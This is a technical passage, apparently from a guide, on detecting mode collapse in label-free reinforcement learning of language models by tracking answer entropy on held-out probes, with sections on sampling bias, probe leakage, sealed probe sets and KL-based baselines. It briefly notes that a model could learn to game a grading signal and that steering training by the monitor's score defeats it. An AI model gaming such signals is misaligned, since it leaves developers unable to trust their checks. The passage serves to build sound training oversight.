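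The score depends heavily on the similarity measure. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.7 between responses with different ideas. If every pair among 16 stories had that similarity, the score would be only 3.9, and with 32 stories it would be 5.0. Scores are therefore comparable only between checkpoints measured with the same similarity function and number of samples.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces variants that give more or less weight to rare items. The infinite-order version, which is one divided by the largest eigenvalue, is the most sensitive to duplicates, so it is a sensible second measure for checking whether a model keeps writing the same story.

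### Sampling error and bias

Even with perfect grouping, N samples give only an estimate of the entropy. The earlier prompt, whose four answers have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, has a true entropy of 1.28 nats. If the monitor takes 16 samples, its estimate cannot exceed ln 16 = 2.77 nats, because 16 samples contain at most 16 different answers.

The standard error of the estimate is roughly

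√((Σ p (ln p)² − H²) / N),

which gives 0.11 nats. The true figure is slightly higher with so few samples, about 0.13. A change of 0.1 or 0.2 nats on one prompt could therefore easily be chance. The mean over 200 such prompts is much more precise, with a standard error below 0.01.

Entropy estimates from small samples are too low on average, because chance makes the observed shares more uneven than the real ones and rare answers may not appear at all. With 16 samples, an answer with probability 0.1 is missing 19% of the time. Averaging over prompts doesn't remove this bias. The Miller–Madow formula approximates it as −(K − 1)/(2N), where K is the number of possible answers and N is the number of samples. With K = 4 and N = 16, the bias is −3/32, or about −0.09 nats, roughly ten times the standard error of the 200-prompt mean.

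A constant bias would cancel when comparing two checkpoints, but this one shrinks as the answers narrow:

| Answer probabilities | True entropy (nats) | Average estimate from 16 samples (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty answers, 0.05 each | 3.00 | 2.32 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| One answer, 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model moved from the first row to the second, its entropy would fall by 1.72 nats, but the monitor would show an average fall of only 1.14. The same bias makes the difference between many-answer probes and single-answer controls look smaller than it is, because the probes usually have more answers, so their entropy is underestimated more.

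Bias can also exaggerate a fall. If a model moves from two equally likely answers to one answer with probability 0.90 and 40 rare ones sharing the rest, the true entropy stays at 0.69 nats, but the average estimate drops from 0.66 to 0.37. An alarm would still be reasonable, because one answer has grown from half of the responses to nine in ten. The top answer's share, which has much less bias, would show this growth directly.

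Taking fewer samples at later checkpoints lowers measured entropy even if the model hasn't changed. If a developer measured the reference model with 64 samples per prompt and later checkpoints with 16, the entropy of the four-answer prompt would appear to fall by 0.08 nats. Over 200 prompts, that is about eight times the standard error of the difference.

Corrections can reduce the underestimate of entropy but may not remove it. The Miller–Madow correction adds (k − 1)/(2N) to the estimate, where k is the number of distinct answers observed and N is the number of samples. With twenty equally likely answers, 16 samples contain about 11 of them on average, so the correction recovers only about half of the missing 0.68 nats. According to McCabe and colleagues, no known estimator that allows for unseen answers is unbiased.

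They tested other corrections, treating estimates from 100 samples as the true entropy. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers, the uncorrected estimate from ten samples was typically off by 1.3 to 1.4 nats. Their own correction, which estimates how many answers are still unseen, reduced the error to between 0.8 and 0.9 nats. But on three questions where the true entropy was below 0.05 nats, the corrected estimate was about ten times too high, because a very rare answer appeared early. A monitor most needs to be accurate on prompts like these, where nearly all the probability is on one answer.

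It is therefore safer to track the uncorrected estimate with the same number of samples per prompt (N) throughout, and to use a corrected estimate as a check. Doubling either the samples per prompt or the number of similar prompts reduces the standard error of the mean by about the same amount, but only more samples per prompt reduce the bias.

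## Keeping the probes held out but close to the training data

Entropy on a probe is informative about other prompts only if the model never trains on the probe. Suppose the fire-triangle question is accidentally included in the training prompts of a model that gives each of the three answers a third of the time. By the majority-vote formula with β = 1, three full updates would raise one answer's probability to 91% and cut answer entropy from 1.10 nats to 0.37. This would happen in a healthy run too, because voting rewards agreement on every training prompt.

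A probe can also be too far from the training data. A model trained on competition mathematics may still name as wide a variety of cheeses as before, long after its mathematics has started to go wrong. To choose a useful distance, a developer needs to know roughly how narrowing spreads from one prompt to another.

### How narrowing spreads

Ding gives the most detailed account in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. The theory starts with N training problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of −) are

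zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects all the problems with a strength set by λ. In a language model, v could stand for anything that moves many answers the same way, such as a preference for a certain number or answer format.

With three samples per vote, training pushes a problem's log-odds by an average of F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of +. The push is toward whichever answer is already more likely. Each problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, but v receives the pushes from every problem.

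If half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, their pushes on v cancel. The table shows the effect of a shared nudge towards + that raises a probability of 60% to 65%.

| Problems | Push from those leaning + | Push from those leaning − | Average push on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure, balanced | 0.048 | −0.048 | 0 |
| 60% sure, after the nudge | 0.068 | −0.024 | +0.022 |
| 90% sure, balanced | 0.072 | −0.072 | 0 |
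| 90% sure, after the nudge | 0.063 | −0.081 | −0.009 |

A shared shift grows while the slope of F, averaged over the problems, is positive. Problems on which the model is undecided amplify the shift, while those on which it is confident dampen it. If the model is equally confident in its preferred answer on every problem, the shift grows while that confidence is below about 79%.

The shift must also grow enough to change answers before the problems become confident. Each problem settles at a speed proportional to 1/N, whereas the shared shift grows at a rate that depends on λ² but not on N. A larger training set therefore gives the shift more time. The logarithm of its total growth is

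Λ = λ²N ln(0.096/F₀),

where F₀ is the size of each problem's initial push and 0.096 is the largest push possible. In simulations, collapse became more likely than not when Λ passed about 2.6. With λ = 0.1 and problems that started 62% sure, this took about 540 problems. It took only 189 when they started 54% sure, but 8,740 when they started 75% sure. Above the threshold, every problem ended with the same answer.

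A formula in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) shows why averaging updates does not remove a push they share. If the updates from N problems have correlation ρ in some direction, the variance of their average is proportional to ρ + (1 − ρ)/N. With ρ = 0.05, the shared part, ρ, accounts for 5% of the variance for one problem and 63% for a batch of 32. Wilson and colleagues found that wrong votes cancel, but this cancelling does not remove the shared part.

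### Removing the shared direction

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The task was to decide whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. After brief training with labels, the network trained on its own majority votes.

One version ran the network twice, the second time with the two halves of the input swapped, and subtracted one result from the other. The subtraction cancels any shift that affects every input equally, so this version had almost no shared direction. None of its 168 runs collapsed, but 335 of 336 runs collapsed when Ding added a strong shared bias. This is strong evidence that the shared direction causes the collapse in this network.

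The ordinary network also behaved broadly as the theory predicts. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 training problems, but all six did with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3, which increases starting entropy without changing the network's weights, raised the number of collapses from 29 to 37 out of 42.

The theory is less useful for forecasting a particular run. Ding's best forecasts from the initial network were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One reason is that the couplings change during training.

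Ding's theory fits the stability that He and colleagues saw with small training sets, although Ding did not test pretrained language models. With 512 problems, their model collapsed on all three random seeds. After 600 steps, its KL divergence from the reference model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Base models also started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned counterparts and collapsed sooner, but fine-tuning changes more than entropy.

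At the extreme, a model gives one answer to every problem. For the collapsed model that Shafayat and colleagues inspected, that answer was "1".

Entropy on the probes can fall without this kind of collapse. Ding's theory includes a second coupling, in which making the model more confident in its answer to one problem also makes it more confident in its separate answers to others. This coupling protects against the model giving the same answer to different problems, but it would still narrow the range of answers to a probe.

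Pooling the answers from many probes helps show whether the model has settled on an answer to each question separately or now picks the same label every time. Suppose there are 20 questions, each with two valid options labelled A and B in random order. If the model settles on one option for each question regardless of its label, about half of the pooled answers will be A, and their entropy will be close to 0.69 nats. If it always picks A, the pooled entropy will be zero. The average entropy per probe is zero in both cases.

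### What makes a prompt close

Here, two prompts are close if an update on one changes the answers to the other. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures this by comparing gradients, the directions in which the parameters must move to improve success on each prompt. A positive score means that a small update that improves success on one prompt tends to improve it on the other. Measuring success requires an answer key, but for an unlabeled probe, a developer could instead use the gradient of the probability of the model's most likely answer.

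Comparing full gradients takes a lot of compute in a large model, but *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) points to clues that take less. It reports that updates to two tokens affect each other noticeably only if the model's internal representations are aligned and its next-token distributions are similar. The effect is strongest between occurrences of the same token when the model's predictions are uncertain at both. A good near probe should therefore use the training format, require similar tokens in the answer, and start with high entropy.

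The solution method may matter as much as the subject. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) compared correct solutions to the same MATH-500 problem. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different methods, which had weak or even negative effects. Two algebra problems that need different methods could therefore be further apart than their shared subject suggests.

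Entropy will probably change less on even a close probe than on the training prompts. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports experiments that shifted one behavioural trait of a model, such as agreeableness, and measured the effect on other traits. The other traits typically shifted about a quarter as much as the targeted one. If entropy behaved similarly, a fall of 1 nat on the training problems would come with a fall of about 0.25 nats on the probes. Traits are very different from answers, so this is only a rough guide to how sensitive the monitor needs to be.

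### Three groups of probes

Because the right distance is uncertain, a developer should use several. For a model that trains on mathematics problems and writes each answer as a number in a box, the groups might look like this:

| Group | Example | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Near: same subject and format | Give one possible number of years before a man has between 80 and 100 trees | 9, 10 or 11, in a box |
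| Middle: same subject, another format | Name one type of quadrilateral with two pairs of parallel sides | Rectangle, rhombus and others, in words |
| Far: unrelated | Name one component of the fire triangle | Heat, fuel or oxygen, in words |

Some of the far prompts should use the training format, for example by asking for any number from 1 to 10 in a box. If entropy falls on these prompts but not on the other far prompts, the narrowing depends on the format rather than the subject.

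The groups should have similar starting entropy. Otherwise, the far group might stay level only because it had little entropy to lose.

| Movement in entropy | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No group falls | Narrowing has not spread to the probes, though the model may still be locking in on individual training problems |
| Only the near group falls | The narrowing is specific to this kind of problem, or near probes have leaked into training |
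| Near and middle fall, far stays level | The narrowing extends across the subject but not beyond it |
| Near falls first, then middle, then far | Narrowing is spreading through shared parameters |
| Only the far group falls | Far probes have leaked, or another part of the training data has affected them |
| All groups fall suddenly together | The sampling settings or answer extraction may have changed |

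These readings are predictions from the theory and from studies of other kinds of training. Some of the evidence that prompts near the training data change first comes from *Break Step* (2026), in which models trained repeatedly on their own outputs. For some requests, the software reused the same random draws in every generation. When this affected 30% of requests, StableLM-3B lost diversity on those first and on the others about two generations later. In a smaller model, by the third generation, one phrase appeared in 43% of the outputs for affected requests and in none of the others. But the affected requests had a random seed in common, not a subject or format.

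Jin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with true labels. Its entropy on the text of prompts fell for both mathematics and other fields, but more for mathematics. Because the training used correct rewards, a larger fall on probes close to the training data does not by itself indicate lock-in.

Whether a probe counts as far from the training data depends on the range of training prompts. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, gave models random rewards on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 varied ones. Training on the narrow set could improve mathematics performance if the model already favoured correct answers, but training on the broad set raised entropy and damaged the model's abilities. The two sets differed in size as well as range, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. With a broad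 training mixture, there may be no unrelated prompts to use as probes, and a rise in entropy on the probes can also be a bad sign.

Steady entropy on prompts far from the training data is weak evidence against lock-in, because reinforcement learning can leave distant tasks almost untouched. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), for example, Olmo 3 models kept about all of their diversity in creative writing.

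A developer can test the probe groups by making a copy of the model collapse on purpose. He et al. collapsed seven models in 14 to 195 steps by using one problem per parameter update. Sampling the probes during such a run would show which ones change in entropy, and how early. Probes whose entropy stays level even then are too far from the training data or have too little entropy to lose.

### How probes leak into training

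Probes leak especially easily into label-free training because a prompt can be used without an answer key. If a developer collects unlabeled prompts from old logs, those prompts may include the monitor's own requests. The monitoring logs should therefore stay separate from any source of training prompts.

A search for identical text will find copied probes but miss reworded ones. For example, a training set that includes Natural Questions may contain the original version of a probe taken from AmbigQA or MAQA.

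A training question with only one right answer can also lower entropy on a related probe. Training on "Which faction won the English Civil War?" may make a model say "Parliamentarians" more often when a probe asks it to name either faction. Entropy would then fall because the model had learned who won. A search for overlap should therefore look for the names and answers in each probe as well as its wording.

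Some training systems also write their own prompts. In R-Zero, one model proposes tasks for another and earns the most reward when the solver is about 50% confident. A question with two equally good answers would produce that level of confidence, so the proposer could learn to write prompts with several valid answers, like the probes, without anyone intending it. If the solver then trained on these prompts by majority vote, it would practise choosing one valid answer, and a fall in entropy on the real probes would partly reflect that practice. Someone should regularly read a sample of the generated prompts and count those with several valid answers.

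Memorised text causes a different problem, because its entropy may be close to zero from the start. *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Shim, 2025) measured next-token entropy while models read passages from books, and divided it by the entropy of the average prediction over the whole passage, so that 0 means complete certainty. After 600 tokens of context, Llama 3.3 scored 0.015 on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 0.19 on Kant's *Critique of Judgement*. Shim attributes the *Alice* score to memorisation.

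A request to continue a famous passage is therefore a poor probe. Screening for starting entropy removes such prompts, but it can't prevent a model from memorising a public dataset later in training. Newly written prompts are safer, though a developer still has to check their valid answers.

### Steering by the probe score

Training on the probe score would remove its value as an independent warning. A developer would be doing this by adding a reward for high entropy on the probes, or by adjusting the training settings until the score stops falling. Some methods that use entropy to steer training do help, but they measure it on the training prompts.

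Ding tried a similar remedy on the small Transformer, adding a reward bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. Without the bonus, seven of eight runs collapsed to one answer. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 did, but accuracy still fell to roughly chance because the network confidently followed an arbitrary rule that produced balanced answers. Pooled entropy looked healthy because training had rewarded it, but the network now failed along another shared direction.

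Rewarding a model for splitting coin flips evenly between heads and tails could fail in the same way. Baldelli and colleagues found that skill at random choice carries over unevenly to other tasks.

Using the score to choose a checkpoint does less harm, because it doesn't affect the model's training. Suppose 20 checkpoints have narrowed equally, and chance differences between prompts give each one's mean entropy a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. If those differences are independent, the checkpoint with the highest mean entropy will look about 0.04 nats better than it is. This error grows if the developer compares hundreds of checkpoints and training settings, and it can hide a small decline in entropy.

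### A sealed second set

The best protection is a second probe set that is not used for routine decisions. After screening, the developer randomly splits the prompts in each distance group into an open set and a sealed set, keeping different versions of the same question together. The developer monitors the open set for warnings during training and keeps the sealed set out of the monitoring software except at a few times fixed in advance, such as the end of the run.

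If entropy falls similarly on both sets, the narrowing is not specific to the open prompts. If it stays level on the open set but falls on the sealed set, the developer has probably tuned the run to the open prompts. If it falls only on the open set, those prompts may have leaked into training. With a standard error of 0.02 nats on each mean, the two sets could easily differ by 0.05 nats by chance, so small differences are weak evidence.

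Shafayat and colleagues' results suggest that a run usually starts to go bad at about the same step on separate held-out sets. They set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used the labels to find the step with the highest accuracy. Accuracy on three other test sets was also near its peak at that step. They measured accuracy rather than entropy, so the result may not fully apply to probes.

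Adding a sealed set takes little extra compute if the developer saves checkpoints. Monitoring the open set of 200 probes at 100 checkpoints, with 16 samples per probe, takes 320,000 responses. Sampling a sealed set of the same size on the reference model and four later checkpoints adds 16,000, or 5%.

The greater difficulty is finding enough good prompts for both sets. Splitting the 539 question pairs from Goloburda and colleagues evenly between the open and sealed sets would leave about 270 in each before screening. Halving a set also raises the standard error of its mean by about 41%, so a small fall in entropy would take longer to detect with the open set. A developer with too few prompts for an even split could make the sealed set smaller and use it to check only for large differences.

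If the developer changes the training settings and tries again because of the sealed set's result, that set has influenced the next run and now belongs with the open set. Each such decision requires a fresh sealed set, so it is worth keeping some screened prompts in reserve.

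## Taking a baseline from the reference model

An answer entropy of 0.9 nats on a set of probes could be normal for a model that started at 1.0 and a bad sign for one that started at 1.8. The monitor therefore tracks the drop from reference, which is the reference model's answer entropy on a prompt minus the current checkpoint's. Part of that drop may be harmless, because a model also loses entropy when it stops giving wrong answers, and a good baseline has to allow for this.

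### Which checkpoint to compare with

A developer could compare the current model with the pretrained base model, with the checkpoint where label-free training starts, or with the checkpoint from the previous round.

The base model usually has the most entropy to lose, but comparing with it mixes the effects of label-free training with those of earlier training, which can be very large. On Ansari's random-number prompt, Qwen3-4B-Base had 3.15 nats more entropy than its tuned version, so a run that started from the tuned model would show that drop from the base model before its first update.

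With the tuned model as the reference, the drop correctly starts at zero, but on that prompt it has almost no room to grow. Starting points like this are common. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) cites eleven earlier studies in which reinforcement learning made language models' outputs less diverse. Choosing prompts on which the tuned model still varies its answers solves this problem. Earlier training failed to narrow those answers, so they may also be slow to narrow now, and a steady result on them is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be for a base model.

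Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous round's can miss a slow decline. Suppose entropy falls by 0.01 nats a round for 60 rounds, from 1.28 to 0.68. With 200 probes and 16 samples each, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 0.013 nats, so no single round's drop would look unusual. The drop from a fixed starting point reaches 0.05 nats after five rounds, nearly four standard errors.

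The best reference is the checkpoint where label-free training starts. Measuring the base model once is still worthwhile because it shows how much variety the model lost before that point. Changes between rounds help show when a sudden collapse happened, and the developer can calculate them from the same saved measurements.

### Keeping the reference frozen

The monitor should keep the original reference model as its baseline, even though some training algorithms update the reference in their KL penalty during training. If the baseline changed too, each update would shrink the measured drop in entropy and hide the slow decline.

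Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, made a similar choice when training a language model to grade exam answers. After each step of the model's reasoning, they estimated the mark it would give and penalised large moves away from the right mark. They took these estimates from a frozen checkpoint to keep the signal stable and prevent the model from learning to game it. A probe score that never enters the reward is less likely to be gamed, but its stability matters just as much.

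The developer can also check the measurements by sampling the frozen model again late in the run. Its entropy should match the original baseline within sampling error. If it doesn't, something in the sampling software, prompt template or grouping of answers has changed, and the current model's figures are unreliable too.

Any error in the baseline affects every later comparison, so the developer should take extra samples from the reference model. These should be four separate batches of 16, with the entropy calculated for each batch and the results averaged. This halves the standard error compared with a single batch and keeps the bias the same as at later checkpoints, which pooling the samples would not.

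### How far entropy can fall as errors disappear

Suppose the reference model gives three valid answers to a prompt with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong answer with probability 0.1. Its entropy is 1.28 nats. The model is then trained with a KL penalty and a reward of 1 for any valid answer and 0 for the wrong one. The optimal policy multiplies the weight of each valid answer by e^(1/β), so the three keep their proportions of 4 to 3 to 2 while the wrong answer becomes less likely. Once the wrong answer's probability is negligible, the valid answers have probabilities 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, and the entropy is 1.06 nats, which is the reference model's valid-answer spread.

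A majority vote rewards only the answer that started at 0.4. The table compares the two rewards with β = 1, assuming full updates and a KL penalty whose reference is reset to the current policy each round. All figures are in nats.

| Full updates | Any valid answer: entropy | Any valid answer: valid-answer spread | Majority vote: entropy | Majority vote: valid-answer spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
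| 0 | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

When the reward accepts any valid answer, entropy approaches 1.06 nats but never goes below it. Under majority voting, entropy drops below 1.06 at the first update and continues toward zero. The entropy of the reference model's valid answers is therefore the lowest level entropy can reach harmlessly, by losing errors alone. On this prompt, losing errors can explain a drop of up to 0.22 nats, and a larger drop needs another explanation.

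The one-time check of the reference model's answers against a list of valid ones also gives the floor. The developer should keep sampling the reference model until each batch has 16 valid answers, so that the floor has about the same bias as the estimate for a later checkpoint that has stopped making errors.

The most common answer's share also grows when errors disappear, in this case from 40% to 44%. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that each correct response gains probability in proportion to its starting probability, so the most common one always gains the most. Losing errors could explain a rise to 44%, but not a rise to 60%.

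The floor rests on several assumptions:

- Training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective.
- The reward treats all valid answers alike.
- Training teaches the model nothing about which valid answers deserve larger shares.
- A probe that the model never trains on changes as if it had received such a reward.

Wilson and colleagues provide some support for the last assumption. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer. They calculated that the batch's majority-vote update would raise the expected true-label reward on 82% of these prompts, almost entirely because of the other prompts in the batch. Updates can therefore reduce errors on a prompt even when its own reward doesn't help. But these were math problems with one right answer each, so the result doesn't show whether several valid answers would keep their proportions.

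### When a KL penalty fails to preserve the answers

The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper seems to contradict the floor, but their main formula supports it. For two answers a and b with rewards r(a) and r(b), the optimal policy satisfies

ln(p(a)/p(b)) = ln(p_ref(a)/p_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

When the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the answers keep their reference proportions for any β. The optimum is narrow when the reference already strongly favours one answer, or when the rewards differ even slightly. With β = 0.001, which the paper describes as common, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by e^100, or more than 10^43.

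*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL-regularised optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference does, and infers that the policy cannot collapse. This appears to contradict the conclusion above. Both results are correct, but a monitor that takes 16 samples will almost certainly miss an answer with a probability of 10^−43.

Small differences in reward can easily arise, for example from a bonus for short responses. Suppose the favourite in the worked example received a reward of 1.0, the other two valid answers received 0.9, and β were 0.1. The favourite's probability relative to each of the others would rise by a factor of e, and the valid-answer spread would fall from 1.06 to 0.84 nats. A full majority-vote update with β = 1 has the same effect. The model receives no reward on a probe, but a preference for short answers learned on the training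 prompts could still affect its answers there.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested equal rewards by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and giving full reward for either answer in the right format. Across several KL strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred. The runs that settled on 2 are harder to reconcile with the formula, because its optimum keeps the starting model's proportions and so can't reverse the preference.

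The floor therefore describes the optimum correctly, but real training can go below it. When the researchers changed the reward to favour valid answers with low reference probability, many runs learned to give both numbers about equally often, so the task itself did not force the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward. It says the KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse, so the outcome depends on careful tuning.

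### Chance among equally good answers

Training can make a policy concentrate on one valid answer even when the reward scores all valid answers equally. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) demonstrated this with a toy policy that chooses among 20 outputs, three of them correct. They trained it with GRPO and no KL penalty, using five random seeds for each starting point.

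When the three correct outputs began with equal probability, one came to dominate in each of five runs. It was the same output in three runs and each of the others in one. When the outputs began in the ratio 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, the one that began most probable came to dominate in all five runs. In these runs, the entropy among correct outputs fell from 99% of its maximum to about 32%, while nearly all the probability remained on correct outputs. Keeping the starting proportions, as the floor assumes, would have held that entropy at 99%.

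The cause is a feedback loop. The policy samples a more probable output more often, so that output receives more of the upward updates. Lochab and colleagues show that the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct outputs is proportional to the difference between their probabilities. If the two start out equally probable, the expected change is zero, but an uneven batch soon breaks the tie. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds that in GRPO's average behaviour, without sampling noise, the correct answer with the highest starting probability eventually dominates. Chance affects which answer dominates mainly when the leading answers are nearly tied.

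Narrowing can also happen without feedback. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) models what happens when language models learn from each other's published text. If each generation copies a random sample of the last, a word's expected share stays the same, but its actual share drifts at random, and rare words disappear first. Under the same mathematics, with two answers that start out equally likely and 64 samples per generation, the chance that two responses differ falls on average by 1.6% per generation and by 79% over 100 generations. A comparison with only the previous round would miss this decline.

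Which answers win may help distinguish random drift from feedback. Drift leaves expected shares unchanged, so under drift an answer's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share. If all the probes resembled the worked example, with the errors already gone, the reference model's most likely answer would win on about 44% of them under drift and nearly all under strong feedback.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) uses drift as a baseline in a similar way. It calculates how many rare words repeated copying would lose through sampling alone, and attributes any faster loss to the model. A simple model based on three-word sequences matched the calculation closely. The pretrained model OPT-125m lost more rare words than predicted at the first copy and fewer afterwards. These models were trained to copy text, so the results are only a guide to how answers would drift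 under reinforcement learning.

### A control run on true labels

In studies by GX-Chen and colleagues and by Lochab and colleagues, models narrowed even though the rewards were never wrong. A fall below the floor is therefore good evidence of narrowing, but it doesn't show that label-free rewards caused it. If true labels are available for some problems, a control run trained with them can show whether the label-free rewards are responsible.

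The developer trains a second copy of the starting checkpoint on the same prompts, in the same order and with the same settings, but rewards it for matching the true labels. The developer tests both copies on the same probes at the same steps. Wilson and colleagues' comparison of votes and true labels is a good example to follow for the training. Its two runs used the same 256 prompts at each step, with 16 responses per prompt, and differed only in the reward.

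The comparison works because the two rewards differ only on prompts where the majority is wrong, which is where label-free training can lock in an error. Narrowing caused by the optimisation algorithm or by chance should appear in both runs and largely cancel out.

Suppose entropy on the probes starts at 1.28 nats, with a floor of 1.06, and falls to 0.90 in the label-free run and 0.97 in the control. The label-free run ends 0.16 nats below the floor, but the control ends 0.09 below it, so only 0.07 nats can be attributed to the label-free reward. A developer who relied on the floor alone would estimate the damage at 0.16 nats, more than twice that amount.

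The control must start from the same checkpoint, because different checkpoints can respond very differently to the same training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. With one set of responses, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average and the later one gained 4.5. With another set, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points.

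Individual runs also varied widely. The group of 16 runs that gained 4.5 points on average started at 13.5% accuracy, but one run finished at 80%. Random rewards probably cause more variation than true labels do, but a single control run could still mislead, so the control is worth repeating with several seeds.

These results also show the limits of random rewards as a control for developers who have no labels. The case for this control is that a random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so any narrowing must come from the training process itself. But a model that goes from 13.5% to 80% has clearly improved, and its entropy may have fallen for that reason.

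A less complete control still trains on majority votes but uses true labels to remove the wrong ones, as Wang and colleagues did in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. The difference between this run and an ordinary majority-vote run shows the effect of wrong votes. However, the filtered run trains on fewer and generally easier problems, which could also change its entropy.

When the training problems have no answer key, the control has to use problems that have one. A developer who plans to train on unsolved research questions could first run both versions on competition mathematics. This would show how much narrowing to expect from the chosen settings, although the amount may differ on harder material.

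### Choosing prompts without creating a false fall

Each probe needs enough entropy under the reference model for a fall to be visible and, as the Jungle Book question showed, that entropy has to come from valid answers. The developer should therefore set a minimum, such as 0.5 nats, for the spread across valid answers rather than for total entropy.

Screening introduces regression to the mean. Some prompts pass because the model's answers happened to be unusually varied in that batch of samples. In the next batch, their entropy will tend to be lower even if the model hasn't changed.

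Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with two valid answers each, and on every prompt the model gives one answer 90% of the time. The true entropy is 0.33 nats, so none should pass a threshold of 0.5. With 16 samples per prompt, about 68 pass by chance, and their average measured entropy is 0.58. When the developer samples those 68 again, the average is 0.29. If the developer used the screening figures as the baseline, the monitor would show a drop of 0.29 nats before any training.

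Now suppose the pool also includes 200 good prompts on which the model divides its answers evenly. About 196 of them pass, for a total of 264 probes. The average entropy is 0.64 nats in the screening batch and 0.56 in a fresh one. The false drop shrinks to 0.08 nats, which is still far larger than the standard error of the mean.

The solution is to choose the prompts with one batch and set the baseline, including the floor, with another. If the developer uses the second batch to remove more prompts, the baseline has to come from a third. Wilson and colleagues similarly use different halves of the prompts to calculate the updates produced by votes and by true labels before comparing them, because shared sampling noise would make the updates look more alike than they are.

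A fresh batch corrects the baseline but leaves the 68 weak prompts in the set. Taking more samples during screening removes most of them. With 64 samples per prompt, only about ten of the 1,000 would pass.

The same effect works in reverse for single-answer controls. If the developer picks questions with unusually low measured entropy, that entropy will tend to rise in the next batch. The probes' measured entropy would then fall while the controls' rose, shrinking the gap between them even though the model hadn't changed. The controls therefore need a separate baseline batch too.

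## When entropy falls for a good reason

When entropy on the probes falls further than the baseline predicts, lock-in is the most likely explanation, but not the only one. The model may just be making fewer mistakes, since the floor only approximates how far entropy can drop for that reason. It may also have started asking users what they mean instead of guessing, or learned something that favours one answer. A developer can often tell these cases from lock-in by sorting the saved responses and asking the model a few more questions.

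### Wrong answers disappear

Dropping wrong answers lowers entropy even if the valid answers stay as varied as before. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* estimates how much of the variety lost in real models comes from this effect. It compares 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 responses per prompt.

One checkpoint was the base model. Three came from the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines were trained with supervised fine-tuning, preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The remaining six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

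The main diversity score is the average distance between the embeddings of two responses to the same prompt, excluding any written reasoning. The table shows how each stage changed this score, as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
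| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The source of the fine-tuning data seems to affect diversity a great deal. Think was trained on reasoning from only two teacher models. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint but was then trained on examples from more sources, and on a typical task it regained 40% of the diversity that Think had lost.

The 93% for RL-Zero suggests that reinforcement learning from a base model doesn't have to narrow its responses much. However, the RL-Zero models gained little or no accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic problems. They solved 50% to 61% on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A run that removed more errors would probably have lost more diversity.

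The researchers compared the diversity of all responses with the diversity of correct responses on six tasks with checkable answers. If the loss of diversity came entirely from dropping errors, the correct responses would be as varied as before. The table gives the share of the loss that remained among correct responses.

| Task | Share of the loss remaining |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 83% |
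| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (beginner-level programming) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Under 10% |

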